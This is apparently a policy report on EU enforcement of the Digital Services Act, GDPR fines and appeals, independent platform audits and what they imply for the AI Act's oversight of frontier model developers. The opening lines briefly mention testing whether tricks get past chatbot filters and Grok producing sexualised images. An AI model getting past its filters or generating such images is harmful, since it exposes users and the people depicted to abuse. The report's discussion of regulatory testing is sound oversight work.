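The difference between platforms and AI models has exceptions on both sides. Anybody with an account can check whether a chatbot produces sexualised images or whether a well-known trick gets past its filters, which is quite close to a test purchase. Grok's images became a scandal largely because so many people could see them. TikTok's feed is easy to look at, but its effects on children are hard to measure. AI cases will be easiest when anyone can reproduce the behaviour and hardest when the risk is a rare catastrophe.

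The Code of Practice may make some of the hard cases easier. Developers that sign it commit to writing a safety framework that sets out what levels of risk they will accept, and to reporting to the AI Office on how each model compares. The Commission could then check a developer against its own framework, as it did with AliExpress's penalties for sellers and is doing with Meta's minimum age. This gives developers a reason to write cautious, vague frameworks. It also discourages candour, because a developer that describes a risk clearly and doesn't fix it provides evidence against itself. Hiding the risk would also be a breach, but the Commission might never discover it.

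### Are the duties too vague?

Critics can argue that companies don't know what they have to do. Words like "diligently", "reasonable" and "effective" can mean many things, and the Commission decides what they meant after a company has acted. It can also choose which companies and risks to pursue. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing risks to fundamental rights, says that methods for assessing systemic risks under the DSA are missing. It seems harsh to fine a company for using the wrong method while specialists are still designing one.

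Even the word "systemic" is disputed. In finance, a systemic risk usually means that one failure could spread, as when a bank's collapse brings down others. When the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation, it focused on a platform's size and reach. EU Law Analysis (2026) accepts that the judgment moves away from a narrow idea of contagion, but disputes another commentary's conclusion that ideas from finance no longer matter at all.

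The usual reply is that a detailed checklist would be worse, because platforms differ too much for one list to fit both a marketplace and a video app, and any list would soon be out of date. A checklist would also encourage companies to do the minimum, even though they usually know best where their services are dangerous. The law does give some guidance. Article 34 names the risks and the systems to examine, and the Commission can publish guidelines, as it did for elections in 2024. A company can also reply to preliminary findings and appeal to the EU courts.

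The reply works well for Temu. It is hard to think of a reasonable reading of Article 34 that lets a marketplace assess its own risks from general industry information. AliExpress did not need a precise definition of "effective" to know it should remove illegal products soon after finding them. Both companies fell far short of their duties, so the vagueness of those duties made little difference.

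It works less well for addictive design. TikTok and Meta could study the same research as the Commission and reasonably disagree about how much scrolling is harmful or which features to remove. No EU court has yet ruled on a fine for a poor risk assessment, so companies don't know how much disagreement the judges will allow.

The objection is stronger for frontier AI because experts disagree about both the size of the risks and how to measure them. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk and the Code of Practice help, but neither determines how much testing is enough. If the Commission follows its DSA record, it will start with developers that skipped an obvious test or ignored a known problem, and leave disputes over careful but possibly mistaken assessments until later.

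## Did independent audits catch what the Commission later found?

The DSA's independent audits have rarely warned of the breaches that the Commission found. In eight comparable cases across six companies, the auditor had criticised the platform in one, cleared it in two and given no usable opinion in five. In three of those five cases, the auditor declined to judge an issue the Commission was already investigating.

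### How a DSA audit works

Article 37 of the DSA governs the yearly audit of a very large platform. The platform chooses and hires the auditor, and undergoes the audit "at its own expense" (Google, *DSA Audit Implementation Report*, 2025). The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor also cannot have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, though the firm that audits the company's accounts may do the DSA audit.

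The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed audit rules. Before the audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls (its own checks on whether it is complying) and the benchmarks it uses to measure compliance. It must also give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, premises and staff, and must not influence the auditor's methods.

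The auditor then examines the controls and analyses other evidence for every duty. It only has to test the service itself, for example by trying out an algorithm, if it has reasonable doubts or thinks a test is necessary. For risk assessments, the auditor must judge whether the platform identified the right risks and whether its measures are effective, including by comparing the risks before and after the measures were taken.

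For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- "positive", if the platform complied
- "positive with comments", if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks
- "negative", if it did not comply

To draw any of these conclusions, the auditor needs "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. If the auditor cannot reach that level, it must explain why. The report also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative.

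A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has one month to write an implementation report that explains how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justifies not following them. The platform must publish the audit within three months of its completion, according to EUR-Lex.

Platforms have published figures about themselves for years, but *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that critics have often doubted that those figures are complete or reliable. The audits are meant to solve this problem.

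### What the first two rounds found

The first 19 services had to publish their audits by 28 November 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, audited 17 of the 19, according to an analysis for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The second round of audits came out in late 2025, and the third was due around the end of November 2026.

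KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms covered, so it is partly assessing its own work.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
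| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative results in the first round, probably because it includes the two services without an overall opinion.

The overall opinions are of little use, since a platform fails if it breaks one rule out of dozens. The conclusions on single duties are more informative and suggest that compliance improved. But the three percentages for each year add up to 100%, so they must leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor reaches a negative conclusion on a duty one year and no conclusion the next, the platform's record appears to improve.

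Auditors were toughest on duties that are easy to check. Article 16(5) requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about a report of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% a year earlier. On the duty to assess systemic risks, only 5% (one service) were negative, and another 45% were positive with comments.

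Auditors also reached no conclusion on that duty for four services (18%). In the first round, they had declined to judge AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on Articles 34 and 35, which cover risk assessment and mitigation. The Commission was investigating all four.

Some of the results are hard to explain. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of them in 2025, although it kept the same auditor. X received no negative conclusions on single duties in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

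### Audits and Commission findings compared

The table sets the auditors' views beside the Commission's findings on the same duties. "Risk duties" means Articles 34 and 35.

| Service and duty | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X, deceptive design | 2024: insufficient controls | Fine, December 2025 |
| X, advertising archive | 2024: compliant, but hard to search | Fine, December 2025 |
| X, public data for researchers | 2024: not covered in the summary of findings | Fine, December 2025 |
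| AliExpress, risk duties | 2024: declined to judge | Fine, July 2026 |
| Temu, risk assessment | No audit published by December 2025 | Fine, May 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram, risk duties | 2024: declined to judge | Preliminary findings, 2026 |
| TikTok, risk duties | 2024: declined to judge | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| Stripchat, all duties | 2025: positive | Preliminary findings, March 2026 |
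| X, risk duties | 2024: negative on two provisions | No findings after three years |

The audits and the Commission agreed only on X's deceptive design, and only in part. The auditor, FTI Consulting, criticised X for having no established process to spot manipulative design. Its summary does not say that the blue checkmark misled people, which is what the Commission fined X for. FTI finished its report six weeks after the Commission announced its preliminary findings on the checkmark, so it already knew about the Commission's concern.

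The auditor and the Commission disagreed most clearly about Stripchat, a pornography site. It was the only service with a clean audit in 2025, but the Commission provisionally found a breach in March 2026. KPMG had to infer the clean overall opinion from the auditor's conclusions on each article, and the Commission's finding could still change.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors. By the time they finished the first round in the summer of 2024, the Commission had already opened its cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, so they could not have reported the problems first. Temu's audit also came too late. The platform's duties began around the end of September 2024 and its auditor had a year from then to finish, but the Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2025, about two months before that deadline.

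Cases that the Commission opened after an audit are a better test of early warning, but there are few of them. Snapchat's 2025 audit contained no negative conclusions, and the Commission opened proceedings against Snapchat about four months after the second round of audits was published. Opening proceedings shows only that the Commission suspects a breach. X added Grok to its platform during the first audit period, and the Commission is now investigating whether X assessed the risks beforehand. None of the 72 points in FTI's summary mentions Grok.

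Auditors sometimes object to the same things as the Commission. In 2025, one auditor gave an unnamed platform a negative conclusion on deceptive design because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. The Commission objects to infinite scroll, among other features, at TikTok and Meta.

### How the Commission used X's audit

When the European Commission accused X of keeping an inadequate advertising archive, X replied that its auditor had given it a positive conclusion on the archive requirement. The Commission answered in its decision that audits inform its work but do not bind it.

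The Commission then used the same audit as evidence against X. FTI had tried to reach the archive through X's API, the interface that lets other software query it, and received an error message. The DSA expressly requires such an interface, so the Commission said this finding alone pointed to a breach. It also quoted FTI's remark that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user".

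It is hard to see how FTI could report a failed test of a required feature and still find X compliant. In the summary of X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI found that X complied with the duty to keep a public archive, though its approach "may be impractical for users". FTI recommended better search functions, including searches across several countries. The Commission treated the lack of these functions as part of the breach.

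The Commission also looked more closely than FTI did. FTI suggested that X limit the size of a downloadable file listing commercial posts. The Commission examined the version X had published in November 2023 and found that it was too large to open fully in standard software and repeated every entry 57 times. If the file was still like that when FTI saw it, FTI noticed its size but missed the repetition that caused it. The Commission also showed that X's tool could deliver a report in 15 seconds without its deliberate delay of more than three minutes.

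The Commission is known to have relied on an audit for only one of the three fines, the one against X. Its announcement of the Temu fine lists the main evidence, including test purchases, customs data and Temu's own risk assessments. The list contains no audit, though the Commission does not present it as complete.

FTI's failed API test was useful to the Commission even though the Commission thought FTI's conclusion was wrong. A regulator can check a specific observation for itself, whereas the reliability of a "positive" conclusion depends on the auditor's judgement.

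### How X changed its auditor

FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on the risk duties. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but never produced that assessment.

FTI also criticised X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI pointed out that leaving the posts up could also create risks and expected X to assess both effects.

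X refused to carry out these recommendations. According to Albert, X argued in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) that the Commission was still investigating, that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. These reasons have some merit, since a company could spend a lot of money on changes that the regulator then rejects. But FTI had asked for fairly basic things, such as an assessment of each recommendation system, and the Commission was unlikely to object to X doing more of them.

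For the next audit, X hired BDO, another large accounting firm. The resulting report, X (2025), covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO gave no conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. The report also omits the previous auditor's finding that X had breached its risk duties.

The DSA allows a platform to change auditors, and AliExpress did so in the same year. BDO belonged to an industry group that had advised its members to withhold such conclusions, so X could have known what to expect, but Albert does not prove that X chose BDO to get a report that disclosed less.

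### Are auditors right to stay silent?

The industry group is the European Contact Group, which also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In many cases, it advises auditors not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating because, it says, the Commission may have relevant evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about being sued or disciplined if the Commission later contradicts them.

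The official reason is somewhat persuasive. An auditor has to be highly confident in its conclusion, which is harder when a regulator with stronger powers seems to disagree. The regulation also allows an auditor to reach no conclusion if it explains why.

However, someone else may always have better evidence, and an auditor is supposed to judge the evidence it can collect. FTI judged the same duties while the Commission was investigating X, which shows that auditors can do so during an investigation. Daniel Holznagel, whose analysis Albert cites, doubts that there is a proper legal basis for declining to judge duties under investigation. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts this practice.

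When auditors withhold an opinion, they also do the most damage where an audit would be most useful. The Commission's case on X's risk duties is three years old, and appeals could add several more years. If auditors wait for the case to end, the public could go most of a decade without an independent opinion on whether X meets those duties.

### Who sets the standard?

The audit rules require auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform supplies. The European Commission says in the introduction to those rules that if a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor considers the benchmark poor, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments". A platform can therefore pass by setting itself an easy benchmark, with the auditor's doubts recorded only as comments.

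Letting platforms choose their own benchmarks is less of a problem for precise duties, such as publishing a report on time, because they leave little room to redefine compliance. It is more serious for risk assessments, because the DSA does not say how thorough an assessment must be. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) nevertheless counts the publication of these benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first round. Outsiders can see what standard a company chose and argue that it is too low.

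Albert found that auditors mostly avoided the hard questions by checking procedures, such as whether a platform had a documented process and linked each risk to a measure. For example, at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. The auditors did not say that a platform should have assessed a particular feature, because they would first have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact" on risks.

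To reach its findings, the Commission instead bought chargers on Temu and measured AliExpress's safeguards by what they failed to stop. A well-documented process can still produce a bad estimate, which an auditor who looks only at the process will miss.

Auditors can reply that nobody had given them a better standard. KPMG says Articles 34 and 35 drew many comments because they are subjective, and it calls for more guidance. It expects the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors to become the main benchmark for that duty. If so, the Commission can fix much of this problem by publishing more guidelines, though it has been slow to do so.

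### Does it matter who pays?

The most obvious criticism of the audits is that platforms hire their own auditors. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and X's change of auditor shows how easily a platform can replace a critical one.

The defence of having platforms pay their auditors is that companies also pay for their financial audits, that the auditor's fee cannot depend on the outcome, and that most platforms still received a negative overall opinion. Those opinions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a negative conclusion about late notifications does a platform little harm. A negative conclusion on Articles 34 or 35 could help the Commission fine the platform, but only FTI reached any of these in the first round.

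Nobody can say how much of the auditors' caution is due to money, because vague law, fear of liability and habits from financial auditing would all lead to the same conclusions. Outsiders also struggle to tell how well an auditor did its work. Researchers have repeatedly complained that the reports are vague about methods and evidence, and KPMG found that in some 2025 reports auditors did not consistently explain how they had tested each duty.

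An auditor also depends on what the company provides. FTI reported that it had collected less evidence in some areas because X considered the information commercially sensitive or legally privileged. Separately, X objected when the Commission used X's risk assessment as evidence, arguing that this would discourage honesty. The Commission replied that ignoring the assessments would encourage companies to treat them as a formality.

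### External evaluation under the AI Act

The AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose AI models to undergo an annual compliance audit. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, but the developer can do this itself.

The Code of Practice goes further. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to their own testing. The Code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

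The developer then includes any available external reports in the model report it sends to the AI Office, or explains why there are none.

| | DSA audit | External evaluation under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Required by | Law | Voluntary Code |
| How often | At least once a year | As part of assessing a model |
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with each duty | The model and its risks |
| Result | Positive, positive with comments or negative | Test results and analysis |
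| Who chooses the outsider | The platform | The developer |
| Publication | Full report, with confidential parts removed | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce risks |

The Code's approach avoids some of the problems with DSA audits. An evaluator that reports what a model did in a test does not have to decide whether the developer broke the law, so it has less reason to withhold its findings when an investigation starts. Its results are also more like FTI's failed API test, which the Commission could use, than a general verdict on compliance.

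Under the Code, a developer can still choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient and replace one that turns out not to be, as long as the new one is qualified. The developer has to justify its choice to the AI Office, which may discourage the most blatant cases. The evaluators' reports will be harder for the public to check than DSA audits, because the developer does not have to publish them in full. The Commission can rely less on the developer's choice by appointing its own experts to evaluate a model, much as it hired its own testers for Temu.

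The lack of agreed standards may matter even more for AI audits, since DSA auditors at least had a list of legal duties to work through.

OpenAI will have to deal with both systems once the strictest DSA duties apply to ChatGPT. The audit rules already mention chat features based on large language models and list adversarial testing as a method auditors can use. ChatGPT's first audit should be complete by about the end of 2027 and public by about March 2028.

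## What happened after the fines were announced?

Most of the large GDPR fines remain unpaid because the companies have appealed. In the two biggest cases that courts have decided so far, judges agreed that Amazon and TikTok had broken the law but found mistakes in how the regulators had chosen the penalties. The judges therefore sent the orders against TikTok back to the regulator and annulled Amazon's fine, though Amazon changed its practices anyway.

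### Who has paid

The Data Protection Commission publishes a table of its GDPR fines. As of April 2026, the fines totalled €4.04 billion, of which it had collected €20.1 million. Meta paid €17 million of that, for a 2022 decision about Facebook, and Twitter paid €450,000. The rest came in small amounts from Irish organisations such as banks, councils and a credit union. The other 11 fines on large technology companies, worth €4.02 billion, were all under appeal. The oldest, €225 million against WhatsApp, dates from August 2021.

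Under Irish law, a fine is not payable until a court has confirmed it. If the company appeals, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) has to wait until the appeal is over. Otherwise, the DPC asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine and then gives the company 28 days to pay. Uncontested fines can be paid quickly. The City of Dublin Education and Training Board accepted all the findings against it and paid its €125,000 fine within about six months of the decision, according to the DPC. The Irish Examiner's *Data watchdog to collect nearly €18m in GDPR-related fines* reports that Meta's €17 million fine was one of six unchallenged fines the Circuit Court confirmed together in 2022.

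The size of a fine does not fully explain whether a company contests it. Meta did not appeal against the €17 million fine, but its subsidiary WhatsApp appealed against one of €5.5 million. The decision to fine WhatsApp also concerned its legal basis for using people's data, so accepting the decision could have cost the company much more than the fine.

The DPC's table shows that it has collected all of its fines from 2020, although Foxe (2026), in *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, wrote that less than 10% had been paid. The yearly sums in the article match the money received in each year, regardless of when the fines were imposed. The article's overall picture is still right. The DPC told Foxe that it considered none of the fines uncollectable.

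Companies have kept appealing as the DPC has issued more fines. By September 2026, its fines totalled about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). Google went to the High Court to challenge a €403 million fine, imposed partly for unlawful use of location data (O'Loughlin, *Google launches challenge to €403m data protection fine in High Court*, 2026). Tinder challenged an €11 million fine about a month after the DPC's decision of 13 October (The Irish Times, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026).

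These collection figures are a poor guide to the AI Act. Suing the Commission in the EU courts does not automatically suspend its decision, so a company normally has to pay the fine or provide a bank guarantee while the case continues. A frontier developer could still spend years in court, but it would have to arrange the payment or guarantee near the start.

A breach can also cost a company more than the fine. In November 2025, a Madrid court ordered Meta to pay Spanish publishers €479 million for harming its competitors by using an improper legal basis for targeted advertising, according to PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746m GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026). The DPC had fined Meta €390 million over its legal basis for the same kind of advertising, and Meta's appeal against that fine was still pending in April 2026.

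### The WhatsApp case

The DPC told Foxe that many of its unpaid fines depend on a case that WhatsApp brought against the EDPB. In 2021 the EDPB had made the DPC find more breaches by WhatsApp and change its planned fine. The final fine was €225 million. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's ruling. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case, saying that WhatsApp could only challenge the DPC's final decision in an Irish court.

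On 10 February 2026 the EU's top court disagreed with the General Court and ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the EDPB's decision. The decision had left the DPC no discretion and so directly affected WhatsApp (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021*, 2026). The case went back to the General Court, which must now consider whether WhatsApp broke the law. WhatsApp had spent more than three years establishing that it could sue, and the DPC had opened its investigation in December 2018.

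WhatsApp has so far won only the right to have its challenge heard. But six of the unpaid fines in the DPC's table, worth about €2.6 billion, followed EDPB rulings like the one WhatsApp is contesting. Companies can now challenge such a ruling in the EU courts and the final decision in a national court, which could make future disputes even longer. The AI Act avoids this problem because the Commission makes the whole decision itself.

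The DPC itself challenged the EDPB's power to order wider investigations, and lost on the merits in January 2025. The General Court dismissed all three of its cases and ordered it to pay the EDPB's costs, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025).

### TikTok and the other Irish appeals

Some Irish appeals have barely started. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024. Two years later, the courts were still dealing with preliminary issues in LinkedIn's challenge, and the Supreme Court was due to hear an appeal on them (The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026)).

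Meta's attempt to stop a case before a final decision failed more quickly. In May 2026 the High Court rejected all its arguments against the DPC's draft decision on a user's 2018 request for data. The court also held that the DPC can use an inquiry into one person's complaint to order changes to a company's general practices. Meta could face a fine of up to €430 million, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026).

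TikTok's appeal against its €530 million fine for sending data to China has gone furthest. TikTok filed it in May 2025, less than a month after the decision. The company also argued that the Irish constitution lets bodies other than courts exercise only limited judicial powers, and that fines this large are not "of a limited nature" (The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025)).

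On 3 June 2026 the High Court rejected most of TikTok's 11 grounds of appeal and upheld the findings that it had broken the law. One part of the ruling could help the Commission in AI cases. TikTok had assessed whether Chinese law would adequately protect European users' data, and the DPC had found the assessment inadequate. The judge rejected TikTok's argument that it only had to satisfy itself that the protection was good enough. The judge also said that the DPC did not need to examine Chinese law independently and only had to find a gap in TikTok's assessment, as Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains.

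The Commission reasoned similarly when it fined Temu for a poor risk assessment, and could do the same with an AI developer. The Irish judgment on the GDPR does not bind the EU courts, but it is the closest thing so far to a judicial test of this approach.

The judge decided to set aside the DPC's orders requiring TikTok to change its conduct and have the DPC reconsider them, because the DPC had made two mistakes. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted, and it had concluded, without explaining why, that TikTok's new privacy measures did not justify a different response. The judge found that neither mistake affected the findings of breach, but that both might have affected the orders.

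The judge upheld the DPC's power to fine TikTok but left the amount for later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (Mulcahy, 2026) dealt with the fines separately on 30 June. The DPC's September collection total shows that TikTok had still not paid.

### Amazon's €746 million fine

In May 2018 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained about Amazon's targeted advertising. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, led the case. On 15 July 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million and ordered it to change its practices, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day Amazon did not comply.

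Amazon appealed that October. A lower court upheld the decision in March 2025, though its effects remained on hold during any further appeal, according to CNPD (2025). The Administrative Court, a higher court, annulled the decision on 12 March 2026, almost eight years after the complaint.

The Administrative Court agreed with most of the CNPD's findings, including that Amazon had no valid legal basis for the advertising. But it also found two mistakes, each serious enough to justify overturning the fine (PPC Land, *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine*, 2026).

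The CNPD's first mistake was to fine Amazon without examining whether it had been negligent, an omission the CNPD admitted at the hearing. In December 2023 the EU's top court held that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it actually knew. The CNPD had accepted that Amazon's breaches were not intentional and had lowered the fine partly for that reason.

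The rule applied to the CNPD's decision even though the EU's top court stated it more than two years later, because the court's interpretation of a law normally applies from the day the law took effect. The Luxembourg judges also refused to assess negligence themselves, because Amazon was entitled to have the regulator examine the question first, and then a court.

The CNPD had also treated a fine as the automatic result of a breach. The court found no sign that the CNPD had seriously considered the GDPR's other measures, such as reprimands and orders to comply. By the time of the hearing, both sides agreed that Amazon was complying, which makes it harder to justify a large fine as a way of changing its behaviour.

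The CNPD also made a smaller mistake, concerning people's right to object to the use of their data. It had mentioned this right during the investigation, but didn't accuse Amazon of a separate breach of it until the final decision. Amazon had no chance to respond, so the court excluded that finding.

The CNPD can try again, and the test for negligence is not especially demanding. But it must judge Amazon's conduct by the law and practice of the time, when the use of "legitimate interests" for advertising was less settled than it is now. It has not announced a timetable.

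Amazon also won a smaller reduction in France, where the highest administrative court cut a €32 million fine on its warehouse business to €15 million in December 2025. The court did so partly because it ruled that some of the employee monitoring the French authority had punished was legal.

### The Digital Services Act in court

The Commission has won the two main challenges to its decisions about which platforms face the strictest DSA duties. In one, Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, argued that the Commission should count only users who see the other sellers' goods. On 3 September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission could count everyone, because Zalando could not separate those users from the rest. The Commission now lists Zalando with 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business and 26.8 million for other sellers' content, which is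 below the threshold of 45 million.

Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that online shops do not create systemic risks and that the extra duties violated its fundamental rights, such as the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court rejected the challenge on 19 November 2025. It accepted that the duties were a burden but found that EU lawmakers were entitled to impose them on platforms of that size.

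Meta and TikTok won a case against the Commission on a different question, the yearly fee that the DSA lets it charge very large platforms to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee depends partly on how many users each platform has. On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the two companies' fees for 2023 because the Commission had set its method of counting users in the individual fee decisions. The Commission should have used a delegated act, a type of EU rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The court did not say that the method itself was wrong, and it kept the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

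None of these rulings concerned a fine, but X has challenged its €120 million fine in the General Court. That case should give the first indication of how closely the judges will examine the Commission's evidence, procedure and method for setting fines.

### Did the companies change?

Amazon provides the best evidence that a GDPR decision can change a large company's business. It used to cite "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using people's data for targeted advertising, and now asks for their consent. CNPD (2026) attributes this change to the regulator's own decision. The regulator and Amazon both confirmed the company's compliance in court, which makes it unusually well documented, though PPC Land questions how extensive the changes are.

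It is harder to say how much of the change was due to the CNPD. The Administrative Court's president had suspended enforcement of the order in December 2021, so Amazon did not have to comply while it appealed. Other regulators were challenging the same practice, including the DPC, which fined LinkedIn over it. Amazon may have concluded that it would eventually have to change, whatever happened to its fine.

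TikTok's case shows how an appeal can delay compliance. In Ireland, an appeal automatically suspends a fine but not an order to change conduct (Irish Legal News, *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*), so TikTok had to ask the High Court to suspend the order that it stop transferring data to China. The court did so in November 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld the suspension on 30 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal and continued stay on TikTok*, 2026). Five weeks later, the High Court found fault with the order. At the end of June, the Data Protection Commission was to decide "in the coming period" whether to seek new sanctions (The News International, *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review*, 2026).

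The Commission has accepted two action plans under the DSA. It accepted X's on 15 July 2026, more than seven months after fining the company, and Temu's on 26 October, five months after its fine. X is contesting its fine while promising to fix the breaches. As of 6 November, the Commission had listed no accepted plan for AliExpress, which it fined in July.

When the Commission accepts a plan, it judges the promised measures sufficient and sets a deadline for them, but it does not confirm that the company has carried them out. Article 75 of the DSA requires the plan to include an independent audit of its implementation, under much the same rules as the yearly audits. X and Temu therefore hire the auditors who check whether they have kept their promises. These audits may work better than the yearly ones have, because an auditor can compare the service with a specific list of measures instead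 of judging a vague duty. If a company does not follow its plan, the Commission can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

It is too early to tell whether either plan works. For Temu, the obvious test would be to buy chargers and baby toys again and see whether fewer are dangerous.

### Mistakes the AI Office could repeat

| Case | Date of ruling | Result | Why the regulator lost |
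|---|---|---|---|
| DPC against the EDPB | January 2025 | DPC lost | Substance: the EDPB had the power |
| Zalando's DSA designation | September 2025 | Commission won | – |
| Meta's and TikTok's DSA fees | September 2025 | Commission lost | Procedure: wrong type of legal act |
| Amazon's DSA designation | November 2025 | Commission won | – |
| Amazon's French warehouse fine | December 2025 | Court halved the fine | Partly substance: some monitoring was legal |
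| WhatsApp against the EDPB | February 2026 | WhatsApp can sue | Procedure: no ruling yet on the breaches |
| Amazon's Luxembourg fine | March 2026 | Court annulled the fine | Procedure: no assessment of fault or alternatives |
| Meta's 2018 complaint case | May 2026 | DPC won | – |
| TikTok's data transfers | June 2026 | Breaches upheld, orders sent back | Procedure: ignored evidence and missing reasons |

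Most of regulators' losses have been on procedure. A court also overturned the Italian fine on OpenAI on procedural grounds, deciding that the wrong authority had imposed it. Procedural mistakes are easier to avoid than weak cases, but the AI Office could make them at several points.

The AI Act expressly makes fines depend on an intentional or negligent breach, so the Commission is unlikely to overlook the question of fault as the CNPD did. But it will still have to decide whether a developer was at fault. That should be easy if the developer skipped an evaluation that the law plainly requires, but it will be harder if the developer followed a reasonable reading of a vague duty, because the developer can then argue that it had no way of knowing its conduct was unlawful.

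The Commission should also explain why it chose a fine over other measures, such as ordering a developer to reduce a risk. The Luxembourg judgment concerned the GDPR, but EU law generally requires penalties to be proportionate, so a developer could make a similar argument under the AI Act.

Late accusations may be a particular problem with AI, because developers often release new models while an investigation is under way. If the Commission's preliminary findings concern one model and its final decision also covers the successor, the developer could complain, as Amazon did, that it never had a chance to respond. The Commission could avoid this by issuing new preliminary findings, but that would take longer.

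AI developers will probably also submit many expert reports and describe safeguards they added during the case. The TikTok ruling suggests that the Commission can reject this evidence, but has to read it and give its reasons. X complained during its case that the Commission had shown X's lawyers too little of the file. If the General Court agrees, the AI Office may also have to give developers more access to their case files.

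The fee rulings point to a legal risk for the Commission under the AI Act, which reserves some changes for delegated acts, including changes to the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. If the Commission made such a change through guidelines instead, a developer could challenge any decision based on it, even if the change itself was sensible.

The EU courts can change the amount of an AI Act fine themselves, so a mistake about its size does not have to restart the case. They are less likely to uphold a decision that never established fault, or one that punishes a developer over an allegation it had no chance to answer.

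## Has political pressure changed enforcement?

American pressure has probably delayed some EU decisions against technology companies, by four days in the best-documented case and perhaps by several months in the case against X. It has not visibly stopped any. It is harder to tell whether the pressure has made fines smaller or steered the Commission towards Chinese companies, because the Commission issued no DSA fines before the threats began.

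### What the United States has threatened

In February 2025, Donald Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that he saw as unfair to American technology companies. The White House said it would scrutinise the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts how the largest technology companies use their market power. The State Department later called the DSA "Orwellian", according to Jóźwiak.

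The EU and the United States agreed a trade deal in July 2025, with a 15% American tariff on EU exports. In a joint statement that August, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not mention the DSA. The Commission has repeatedly denied that the DSA was a bargaining chip, but Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, as saying that the deal contains "language about no discrimination against US digital actors".

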